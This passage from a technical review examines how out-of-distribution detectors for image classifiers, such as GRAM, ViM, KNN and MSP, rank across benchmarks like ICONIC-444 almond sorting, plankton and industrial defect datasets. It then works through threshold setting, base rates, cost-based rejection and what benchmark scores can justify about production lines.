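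The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough test. The table shows how many points above or below MSP three feature-based detectors scored in near-OOD AUROC. The two CIFAR datasets share a source, and the network is ResNet18 in both cases.

| Detector | ICONIC-444 average | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet subset (200 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
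| ViM | +5.6 | +0.7 | −5.3 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | +3.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Mahalanobis | +2.4 | −3.8 | −21.6 | −21.4 | −20.6 |

Relative to MSP, ViM loses 6 points and Mahalanobis loses 18 when the number of classes rises from 10 to 100, although the kind of image stays the same. Little changes beyond 100 classes. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which could hurt detectors that model each class. But the feature-based detectors are furthest ahead on the Almond task, which has about 1,340 training images per class, hardly more than ImageNet's 1,200 or so. Their success is probably due more to the small number of classes than to the amount of data per class.

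The uniform background may still contribute, since the same detectors beat MSP by more on ICONIC-444 than on CIFAR-10. Nobody has tested this directly by pasting the almonds onto varied backgrounds and running the detectors again. Krumpl and colleagues replaced the natural background with a perfectly even blue, but only to measure the classifier's accuracy. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the original pictures fell from 95.6% to 91.4%. They conclude that the classifier does not use the background, but the drop suggests that it reacts slightly to the background or to the edges that the cutting-out leaves around each almond.

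The number of classes cannot explain GRAM's success, because GRAM stayed ahead on the Food-grade task, which has 324 classes, but failed on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. GRAM may depend on the uniform background more than the other detectors do, because a varying background widens the ranges of values that it treats as normal.

Krumpl and colleagues also report that detection improved overall as the number of classes grew. But the tasks with more classes also have 9 to 39 times as many training images as the Almond task, and in a separate experiment detection got worse when the researchers removed training images. More data may therefore account for the improvement.

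### Other networks on the Almond task

Even with the product fixed, changing the network can rearrange the detectors. Krumpl and colleagues repeated the Almond task with two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and two sizes of vision transformer (ViT). They trained the smallest ConvNeXt both from scratch and from a version pretrained on ImageNet. The near-OOD AUROCs, in percent, were:

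| Detector | Small ConvNeXt, from scratch | Small ConvNeXt, pretrained | Large ConvNeXt, pretrained | Small ViT, pretrained | Large ViT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| KNN | 83.8 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 88.7 |
| ATS | 81.3 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| MSP | 73.1 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| SCALE | 69.4 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| ViM | 62.2 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 84.7 | 86.8 |

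ViM ranks anywhere from last to first across the networks. With the same small ConvNeXt, it scores 62% when the network is trained from scratch and 93% when it is pretrained. KNN ranks second with one network and last with another. Only GRAM's score stays within three points across networks. This makes its lead on almonds more believable, although all these results come from the same modified program.

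A ranking from ICONIC-444 is therefore no more universal than one from CIFAR-10. ViM came second or third on ICONIC-444 with ResNet18 and CCT, but a plant that sorts almonds with a vision transformer should not assume the same result, because its classifier is different even though its images are more like those in ICONIC-444 than those in CIFAR-10.

Pretraining also makes results on the easy tests harder to interpret. With the small ConvNeXt, it raised MSP's AUROC on the extreme group from 57.5% to 93.9%. Some of this gain may arise because the extreme group includes ImageNet pictures, which closely resemble the images used in ImageNet pretraining. A plant's own foreign objects would not have that resemblance.

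### CLIP on almonds

CLIP learned to match images with texts from the web, so it can classify pictures from a written list of classes, without any training images. If it could also recognise foreign objects this way, a factory would need neither a labelled dataset nor a benchmark ranking. Krumpl and colleagues tested three such detectors on the Almond task. MCM compares the picture with a description of each class, turns the similarities into probabilities and treats a low top probability as suspicious. GL-MCM also compares parts of the picture. GalLop adapts CLIP with 16 training images. Their AUROCs, in percent, were:

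| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.7 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| GL-MCM | 43.4 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| GalLop | 73.7 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 87.3 |

The two detectors that use no training images did worse than chance in every group, and worst on the outliers that should be easiest to detect. MCM gave a random artificial image, such as a black frame, a higher outlier score than a random almond in fewer than one in ten comparisons. This is probably because all seven descriptions concern almonds. A real almond fits them all about equally well, so no class gets a high probability. An unrelated picture fits them all badly, but small accidental differences can still favour one class, which makes the top probability higher than for a real almond.

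CLIP could hardly tell the seven classes apart. It labelled 20.3% of the almonds correctly with standard descriptions and 34.7% after the researchers tuned the wording on validation images. Accuracy with GalLop was 78.5%, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary ResNet18. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that close-ups from sorting machines are so rare on the web that almonds on a blue background are themselves OOD for CLIP.

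They conclude that CLIP and similar models cannot serve as a universal solution. The experiment supports this for detectors that rely on written class names for closely related products, but the evidence is less clear for adapted models. GalLop scores about the same on near-OOD and far-OOD images as MSP on the small ConvNeXt trained from scratch, and it does better on the other two groups. It was also trained on only 16 images, while the ConvNeXt used 9,400. CLIP dates from 2021, and the comparison includes no newer or larger multimodal model, so it provides little evidence of how well such a model could work as a validator.

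### Plankton from a water intake

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) is another test with specialised images, in this case marine monitoring pictures of plankton and particles from Daya Bay in southern China. Some of the species matter to industry because swarms of jellyfish can clog the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. The classifier was trained on 54 classes. The near-OOD images were of 26 other kinds of plankton, and one group of far-OOD images covered 12 classes of bubbles, body fragments and other particles. A second far-OOD group came from public datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

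The bubbles and fragments make the plankton study a realistic test, because they come from the same recordings as the valid images and appear constantly in monitoring. Han and colleagues compared 22 post-hoc detectors and found that ViM clearly did best, especially on far-OOD images. This fits fairly well with the other benchmarks, where ViM was among the three best post-hoc detectors for far-OOD images on ImageNet, came second to GRAM on ICONIC-444 and beat KNN on CIFAR-10. An engineer mainly concerned about plainly foreign objects therefore has some reason to try ViM early. The plankton study did not include GRAM, so it can't confirm GRAM's success.

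The way the study reports its results may favour ViM. Han and colleagues trained nine networks and report each detector's result on the network where it did best, which favours detectors whose results vary more between networks. Suppose two detectors have the same average AUROC over many networks, with standard deviations of 2 and 5 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of nine will on average be 3.0 points above the mean for the first detector and 7.4 points above it for the second, so the second will look more than four points better despite having the same average.

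On Almond, the ranking of ViM and GRAM depends on whether the detectors are compared by their best network or by their average. With the best network for each, ViM scores 94.7% and GRAM 93.9%. Averaged over the five versions in the table above, ViM scores 84.3% and GRAM 93.0%. The best-network result is useful to someone who is free to choose the network and has outliers to choose it with, but a plant operator who already has a classifier needs to know how well the detector works with that classifier.

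### From handwritten digits to simulated driving

In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues proposed comparing detectors, which they call supervisors, on increasingly realistic images. Their six test cases run from handwritten digits through CIFAR-10 to a driving simulator and video from real cars, with seven measures for each. They require all detectors that use a network's outputs or activations to use the same network within a case.

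The paper doesn't show whether a detector ranking carries over to realistic images, because it reports results for two detectors on different images. MSP reached an AUROC of 85.7% with CIFAR-10 as the valid images and Tiny ImageNet as outliers. A variational autoencoder reached 100% on simulated driving, with sunny motorways as valid images and either fog or city streets as outliers.

These results don't show that autoencoders are better than MSP, or that detection gets easier on realistic images. The outliers in the CIFAR-10 test included shared classes, which lowers the best possible score. The foggy pictures were the motorway test pictures with fog laid over them, so the whole image changed. Comparing the detectors would require running both on both sets of images.

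The extra measures reveal differences that AUROC does not show. The autoencoder's AUROC was 100% for both fog and city streets, but a plot of the scores showed that those for city streets were much closer to the scores of valid images than those for fog were. Henriksson and colleagues calculated that MSP must reject 77% of the images before the classifier is as accurate on the rest as it was without outliers. Half of the test images were outliers, so a perfect detector would have had to reject only 50%.

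### The saturated benchmark for product defects

Defect detection has had the same problem with rankings for longer. Unlike input validators, defect detectors flag all defects, including ones for which a classifier might have a class. But researchers in this field are also tempted to develop methods on one convenient dataset and assume that the methods will rank the same on others.

On MVTec AD, the best published AUROCs exceed 99.9%, and differences at that level are too small to rank detectors reliably. A product with 20 good and 60 defective test images gives 1,200 pairs of one good and one defective image. A detector with an AUROC of 99.9% ranks about one of these pairs in the wrong order, so a single ambiguous scratch can decide which of two detectors comes first.

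*Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, by researchers at the car parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, compares eight detectors on eight harder datasets. The table shows the AUROCs, in percent, for five of these datasets. The defects in VisA come from a laboratory. SensumSODF (pills), BTAD and VAD contain real defects, and VIADUCT contains real defects or ones modelled on them.

| Detector | VisA | SensumSODF | BTAD | VIADUCT | VAD |
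|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 90.3 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| RD4AD | 95.0 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| MMR | 93.2 | 91.1 | 93.7 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| CSFlow | 90.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| MSFlow | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| GLASS | 94.2 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| SimpleNet | 90.8 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| DRAEM | 89.0 | 86.1 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 57.7 |

GLASS ranks first on the pills and last on VIADUCT. PatchCore ranks seventh of eight on VisA and first on VAD, which shows a product with more than 20 types of defect. The rank correlation between VisA and VAD, calculated from the table, is 0.21, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight detectors. Both datasets show manufactured products, so a ranking on one industrial dataset evidently can't be assumed to hold on another.

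GLASS and SimpleNet are newer than PatchCore and RD4AD, yet they often do worse on the harder datasets. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* attributes this to researchers adapting their methods to MVTec AD. For example, GLASS and DRAEM train on artificial defects, which may look more like the dents and scratches in MVTec AD than like the assembly errors in VAD and VIADUCT, such as missing or wrongly fitted components.

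The choice of measure matters as much on VAD as on ICONIC-444. PatchCore has the highest AUROC, but if the threshold may let through only 2% of the defective parts, PatchCore accepts just 16.5% of the good ones. MMR accepts 27.6%, and three other detectors also accept more than PatchCore. A plant that wants to reduce its inspectors' work would therefore choose MMR over PatchCore.

Part of the decline since MVTec AD may come from stricter testing. Many researchers stop training when the detector does best on the test images, which inflates the published scores. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* instead fixes the length of training in advance. This is fairer, but it can penalise a detector that needs a different length. In a separate experiment on VAD, the paper uses a held-out tenth of the training images, both good and defective, to decide when to stop. SimpleNet's AUROC rose from 68.4% after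 160 passes through the data to 82.5% after 12. RD4AD's rose only from 84.4% to 86.6%, so its lead over SimpleNet shrank from 16 points to 4. Most of the original gap therefore came from SimpleNet's training schedule.

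## From benchmark scores to error rates on a production line

After choosing a detector from a ranking, an engineer still needs to know how many valid items it will reject in a day and how many invalid ones it will let through. AUROC doesn't determine either number, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds and a plant uses only one.

### Equal AUROC, different miss rates

Consider two invented detectors. Detector A gives four fifths of the outliers higher scores than any valid image, but scores the remaining fifth exactly like valid images. Detector B gives four fifths of the valid images lower scores than any outlier, but scores the remaining fifth exactly like outliers. With either detector, a random outlier outscores a random valid image in 80% of comparisons for certain and in half of the other 20%, so both have an AUROC of 90%. Their miss rates, the shares of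 outliers they accept, are very different:

| Valid images accepted | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8% | 95% |
| 95% | 19% | 75% |
| 80% | 16% | 0% |

Detector A misses one kind of outlier, and a stricter threshold hardly helps. Detector B confuses unusual valid items, such as broken almonds, with outliers, but it catches every outlier if the plant discards those items too. A plant that can discard at most 1% of its product needs detector A.

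Real detectors differ in the same way. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, KNN and OpenMax had average AUROCs of 91.8% and 91.3% over all four groups of outliers. At the 95% setting, they accepted 29% and 32% of the outliers. At the 99% setting, KNN accepted 49% and OpenMax 71%, a difference that was hard to predict even from FPR95.

### One invalid item in a thousand

Suppose a sorting line handles one million items a day and one in 1,000 is invalid. Suppose also that the plant uses GRAM, the best detector on ICONIC-444, and that the invalid items are as hard to detect as that dataset's near-OOD images. GRAM would then miss 54.59% of the invalid items at the 99% setting and 35.74% at the 95% setting.

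| Per day | 99% of valid items accepted | 95% of valid items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items wrongly rejected | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Invalid items caught | 454 | 643 |
| Invalid items missed | 546 | 357 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 4.3% | 1.3% |

At the 99% setting, an inspector who checked every rejected item would get one about every eight seconds, around the clock, and would find 22 good items for each invalid one. The 95% setting catches 189 more invalid items but also rejects 39,960 more good ones.

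If $\pi$ is the share of invalid items, $m$ the miss rate and $r$ the share of valid items rejected, the share of rejections that are right is

$$
\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)\,r}
$$

Even a detector that missed nothing would raise the share of correct rejections to only 9% at the 99% setting, because it would still reject 9,990 valid items along with the 1,000 invalid ones. For half of its rejections to be correct, a detector that catches 454 invalid items could wrongly reject only about one valid item in 2,200.

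The same detector looks far more precise in a benchmark. With equal numbers of valid images and outliers, 98% of GRAM's rejections at the 99% setting would be correct. Many tests have an even higher share of outliers. Outliers made up 67% of the images when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 against scenes, and the Almond task has 190,000 near-OOD images and 2,700 valid ones. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) call outlier shares above one half unrealistically high and therefore use only measures that do not depend on the share.

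Some measures assume that valid images and outliers are equally common. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), for example, reports a "detection error" that averages the error rates on the two with equal weight. GRAM has a lower detection error at its 95% setting (20.4%) than at its 99% setting (27.8%). On the sorting line, however, the 95% setting makes about 50,300 errors a day and the 99% setting about 10,500, while a line without a detector makes 1,000. A detector is therefore worthwhile only if a missed invalid item costs much more than a wrongly rejected good one.

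### How many images a 1% threshold needs

The calculation above treats the error rates as known, but a test only estimates them. With the 9,000 valid images of the CIFAR-10 test, the 99% threshold depends on the 90 with the highest scores. If the test images are a random sample of what the line will receive, the true rejection rate at that threshold will probably lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. The Almond task has 2,700 valid images, so only 27 lie above the threshold, and the range widens to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The line with a million items a day would then lose between roughly 6,600 and 14,100 good items daily. A threshold that rejected one valid item in 2,200 would depend on a single image from the Almond test.

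Miss rates need enough outliers, and a perfect result on a few of them proves little. If the true miss rate is $p$, the probability of no misses among $n$ independent outliers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

$$
p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

A plant that has tested 20 pieces of glass without a miss can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 14%. With 300 pieces the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. ICONIC-444 has 500 test images for each class of near-OOD and far-OOD objects, so a detector that caught all 500 images of a class could still miss up to 0.6% of such objects. One miss among the $n$ outliers raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

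These limits assume independent images. Krumpl and colleagues photographed each object only once, which helps, but many plants have several frames of each part. Suppose 300 pictures of glass show ten shards, 30 times each, and the detector's errors on pictures of the same shard have a correlation of 0.5. The pictures are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 15%. Valid images have the same problem. At this correlation, Hönel and Nordqvist's pictures of coupling links would be equivalent to too few independent images to set a 99% threshold.

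### One threshold for every kind of outlier

The 3/n limit applies only to outliers like those in the test. A detector that misses almost no glass may miss most wood pellets at the same threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, measured this with two detectors for CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, and the other was SNGP, a network whose output layer also takes into account how far an image lies from the training images. They set one threshold for each detector, so that it rejected 5% of the valid images, and kept it for all the outlier sets. The results in percent were:

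| Outliers | AUROC, ODIN | Missed by ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| House numbers | 89.9 | 50.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a threshold at which the detector made as many errors on valid images as on CIFAR-100. At that threshold, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of the valid images.

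They criticise benchmarks for setting a new threshold for each outlier dataset, which no plant can do. This criticism applies to FPR95 as OpenOOD v1.5 defines it, since the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers depends on the outliers used. Krumpl and colleagues set the thresholds for their FPR95 and FPR99 using only the valid images, so the criticism doesn't apply to those metrics.

Training a detector on known outliers makes its results even less transferable. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors on outlier datasets, then tested them on unused images from a dataset used in fitting and on a dataset left out of it. With ImageNet as the valid data, a linear detector using the classifier's features had an average AUROC of 98.9% in the first test and 91.7% in the second. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 94.5% and 74.7%, the second of which is below the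 80.8% achieved by a detector without any fitting. The fitted detectors had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such loss, so a plant with a small collection of foreign objects should use it to adjust one setting rather than to train a detector.

### Recalibration after a change

A threshold set in the laboratory keeps its rejection rate only while valid images score as they did there. Hönel and Nordqvist tested a detector on pictures of cables and found that the best threshold was 0.957, but rotated pictures of good cables scored between 1.28 and 1.64. A threshold high enough to accept all of these would also have accepted every defect that scored below it. After they retrained the detector on rotated pictures, the best threshold was 1.251.

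A new classifier can shift the scores even when the images stay the same. For example, training doesn't fix the overall level of the energy score, so two equally accurate classifiers may need different thresholds. Guerin and colleagues stress that the same type of detector isn't guaranteed to perform similarly with another model or in another setting.

The usual remedy is recalibration: the engineer collects recent valid images, scores them and sets the threshold so that it again rejects 1%. This restores the rejection rate but not necessarily the miss rate. Suppose the scores of valid images and outliers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the outliers' average is three standard deviations higher. At the 99% setting, the detector misses 25% of the outliers. Ageing lamps then raise the scores of valid images by half a standard deviation:

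| | Valid items rejected | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1% | 25% |
| Old threshold, outlier scores unchanged | 3.4% | 25% |
| New threshold, outlier scores unchanged | 1% | 43% |
| New threshold, outlier scores raised equally | 1% | 25% |

An engineer who has only valid images cannot tell the last two rows apart. Doing so requires measuring the miss rate again, for example by sending known foreign objects down the chute. Searching the accepted items for misses would also work, but it is slow. On the line with a million items a day, about one accepted item in 1,800 is invalid at the 99% setting, so finding 30 misses would require inspecting about 54,000 items.

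Recalibration usually doesn't require an inspector to check every image. If only one image in 1,000 is invalid, a threshold that rejects 1% of all recent images also rejects nearly 1% of the valid ones. But setting the threshold this way is unsafe during a fault. If 5% of recent images are out of focus and have the highest scores, a threshold that rejects 1% of all images will accept four fifths of them.

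### Choosing the threshold by cost

Neither 99% nor 95% has any special status, and a plant can instead choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If a wrongly rejected valid item costs $C_{\text{reject}}$ and an accepted invalid item costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, the expected cost per item is

$$
K=(1-\pi)\,r\,C_{\text{reject}}+\pi\,m\,C_{\text{miss}}
$$

The table applies this to the sorting line, with GRAM's error rates. A wrongly rejected almond costs one cent, and removing an invalid item costs nothing extra. The costs are in euros per day:

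| Cost of one missed invalid item | No detector | 99% setting | 95% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 100 | 154 | 535 |
| €1 | 1,000 | 646 | 857 |
| €10 | 10,000 | 5,560 | 4,070 |

Each choice is the cheapest in one row. The 99% setting saves money once a miss costs more than 22 times as much as a wrong rejection, and the 95% setting is cheaper still above a ratio of about 210. If only one item in 10,000 were invalid, both break-even ratios would be ten times higher. The response to a rejection also matters. If every rejection, right or wrong, stopped the machine at a cost of €5, the 99% setting would save money only if a miss cost more than about €115.

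Franc and colleagues derive the best possible rule for single images. They also count $C_{\text{correct}}$, the cost of correctly rejecting an invalid image, and $R(x)$, the expected cost of a wrong label if the image is valid. The plant should reject image $x$ if

$$
R(x)+(C_{\text{miss}}-C_{\text{correct}})\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{valid}}(x)}>C_{\text{reject}}
$$

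The last fraction on the left, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the image is among invalid and among valid images. If a miss costs €1, a rejection costs one cent and the label is certain to be right for a valid image, the plant should reject images that are more than ten times as probable among invalid images as among valid ones. If a wrong label costs two cents and the classifier has a 30% chance of giving one, $R(x)$ is 0.6 cents and a ratio of four is enough to reject the image. The plant can therefore add the scores of a detector for foreign content and a detector for wrong labels, with suitable weights, and apply one threshold to the sum.

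In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and Franc and colleagues acknowledge that costs are hard to set because they often come in different units. A recall or an injured customer is harder to price than an almond. But to use the first table, the plant only needs to judge whether the cost ratio is below 22, above 210 or in between.

Franc and colleagues also offer a version without costs for rejections and misses. The engineer sets the smallest acceptable share of accepted valid images and the largest acceptable miss rate, then picks the threshold with the fewest wrong labels among the accepted valid images. If no threshold meets both limits, the detector fails. A plant that demands 99% acceptance and at most 10% misses would find GRAM unsuitable for near-OOD objects. In their own experiments, Franc and colleagues required the detectors to accept only 80% of the valid images,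 which is far too lenient for a food producer.

### The dispute over AUROC

Hendrycks and Gimpel had good reason to choose AUROC, because the right threshold depends on how a user weighs misses against false alarms, and researchers who publish a detector can't know that for every user. They noted that AUROC is not ideal when valid images and outliers differ greatly in number, so they also reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. If outliers are the class to be found, precision is the share of rejections that are right and recall is the share of outliers caught.

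AUPR doesn't solve the base-rate problem for a plant, because its value depends on the share of outliers in the test set. In the test of CIFAR-10 against scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUPR of 97% for finding outliers, but random guessing would have given 67%. On a line with one invalid item in 1,000, guessing would give 0.1%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that AUPR is generally the better measure when one class is rare, in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. AUROC at least stays the same when only the proportions change, so researchers can compare detectors across uses with different shares of outliers.

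There is also a theoretical argument for measures that do not fix a threshold. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the likelihood ratio is the best score for separating outliers from valid images, whether a user limits one error rate or weighs both, and that only the threshold changes. A detector that computed this ratio exactly would therefore be best for every plant. Real detectors only approximate it, so their ranking can change with the threshold, as it does for detectors A and B. This weakens the argument most at the strict settings that factories need.

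Krumpl and colleagues warn that a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still have a high miss rate. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of industrial arc welding, calls the choice of threshold critical in real applications. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that monitor software agents trained by trial and error. On simple anomalies, much the same detectors scored best on AUROC, false-alarm rate and delay before an alarm, but on harder anomalies the best detectors differed by measure. Delay also matters in a factory, where a cracked tool can damage dozens of parts in two minutes.

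AUROC and FPR95 cover only objects that receive a score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that when a program first locates objects in a picture and then scores them, neither measure counts the unknown objects it fails to locate. The same could happen with a sorting machine that cuts each item out of a continuous camera image, if it failed to detect a transparent glass shard against the bright backdrop.

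Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false-rejection rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it rewards detectors that leave a wide gap between the scores of valid images and outliers. A wide gap would make the exact threshold less critical. But rescaling the scores changes the AUTC, as its inventors acknowledge. For example, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring both the scores and the threshold changes the AUTC but leaves every decision the same. A gap is also useful only if it is wide compared with the drift in the scores, and a benchmark without drift can't be used to check this.

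Hönel and Nordqvist argue that AUROC is useful for comparing methods on the same dataset, but rarely suitable for judging how a method will perform in a factory. Researchers could serve both purposes by publishing the whole ROC curve, which shows the miss rate for every possible rejection rate. Franc and colleagues already use the curve to find which combinations of miss rate and rejection rate a detector can reach. From a published curve, each plant could look up the point that suits its costs, provided the test had enough valid images. On the Almond task, however, the point at which a detector accepts 99.9% of valid images depends on fewer than three almonds.

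## Which claims about production a benchmark can support

An engineer who reads a benchmark result usually wants to draw a conclusion about a machine that played no part in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, compare this step with the use of psychological tests. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), they note that an employer who hires people by their intelligence scores is relying on more than the scores. The employer also assumes, for example, that solving puzzles has something to do with the job. They write this as

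$$
M\wedge A\rightarrow I
$$

where $M$ is the measured result, $A$ stands for the additional premises and $I$ is the conclusion. If one premise is false, the conclusion loses its support, however careful the measurement was.

Generalizing a benchmark score to more images from the same source requires only that the test images be independent of the detector, randomly drawn and numerous enough. A CIFAR-10 test can meet these conditions, but its result then applies only to other CIFAR-10 images.

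### Four claims and their premises

The table lists four claims about a production line, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Premises | Supplied by a CIFAR-10 result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is implemented correctly and catches gross outliers | The program reproduces known results; gross faults at the plant resemble those in the test; the plant's classifier suits the detector | The program reproduces known results |
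| Detector A beats detector B on this line | The order stays the same with other images, outliers, classifiers and thresholds; the gap is larger than chance | The gap is larger than chance on CIFAR-10 |
| The detector misses at most a stated share of invalid inputs | The test outliers are a random sample of those on the line; there are enough of them; neither the threshold nor the line has changed | None |
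| The remaining risk is acceptable | The miss rates hold; the plant knows how often each fault occurs and what harm it does; someone responsible has set a limit | None |

CIFAR-10 is well suited to finding programming errors because engineers can compare their results with published ones. Zhang and colleagues reported a near-OOD AUROC of 90.64% for KNN, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. If an engineer repeats their test and gets 90.5%, the program is probably correct. A result of 9.4% would mean someone had reversed the sign of the score. The engineer can check in minutes whether the detector also catches gross faults at the plant by covering the lens and switching off the lamps.

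Results on CIFAR-10 can suggest which detectors to try, but they aren't enough to choose between two of them, because GRAM ranked near the bottom on CIFAR-10 and first on ICONIC-444.

Stating a detector's miss rate for a production line requires testing it on outliers from that line. If a detector rejected a million images of house numbers without a miss, its miss rate for metal shavings would still be unknown.

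Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on more than error rates. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a decision based on a score reflect real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. In a factory, a detector that rejects 1% of all parts might reject 10% of the parts from one supplier. Operators who see too many false alarms might start to ignore them. Neither problem would show up in an average over separate images.

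### New test images for old classifiers

The best evidence that benchmark results can carry over comes from classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedures by which other researchers had built CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took new pictures from the same sources, Tiny Images and the photo site Flickr, and followed the original labelling instructions. The results were CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images, and ImageNetV2, with 10,000. They then ran existing classifiers on the old and new images. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

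| Dataset and classifier | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Even the best CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on CIFAR-10 alone, had found losses of 4 to 10 points, with smaller losses for newer, more accurate classifiers.

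To explain the losses, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a classifier's error rates on the old and new test images, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error rates on unlimited images from the same two sources:

$$
L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})
$$

Three things could explain why classifiers scored lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test images: years of tuning on the old test images, a real difference between the old and new images, and chance in drawing the new ones. Chance accounts for about one point. If tuning were the main cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. That leaves a real difference between the images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their new candidate images, the original accuracies returned almost exactly.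 How strictly people select images can therefore change a score by ten points.

In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the old and new CIFAR-10 images differ. They applied MMD, one of the batch tests, to features from a network trained without labels. With 500 images from each set, the test detected a difference in 99.7% of trials, and with 100 it did so in about a third. Even a careful copy of a dataset can differ measurably from the original. A plant that photographs its test objects in a laboratory should expect a larger difference.

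### Classifier rankings on unfamiliar images

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 closely copy the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a model ranking that holds on them is weak evidence that it will hold on factory images. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 web images each. A program chose the images by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine types of network on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each.

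In Salaudeen and Hardt's test, nine networks ranked exactly as they do on ImageNet, although their accuracies were lower, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. Two unrelated rankings of nine networks would match only once in 362,880 cases. But the networks span about a decade of progress, so some of the gaps between them are large, and the images still come from the web. They limit their claim to rankings and warn against extending it to other uses of benchmarks.

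Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each of six datasets of images collected for a practical purpose. The slope in the table is the gain on the practical task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, among networks above 70%. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Slope |
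|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, a network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet gains half a point or less. The satellite images left little room to improve, because most networks already reached 99%. On the eye images, larger inputs, more training images and more varied alterations of those images could still raise the score, but a newer network did not.

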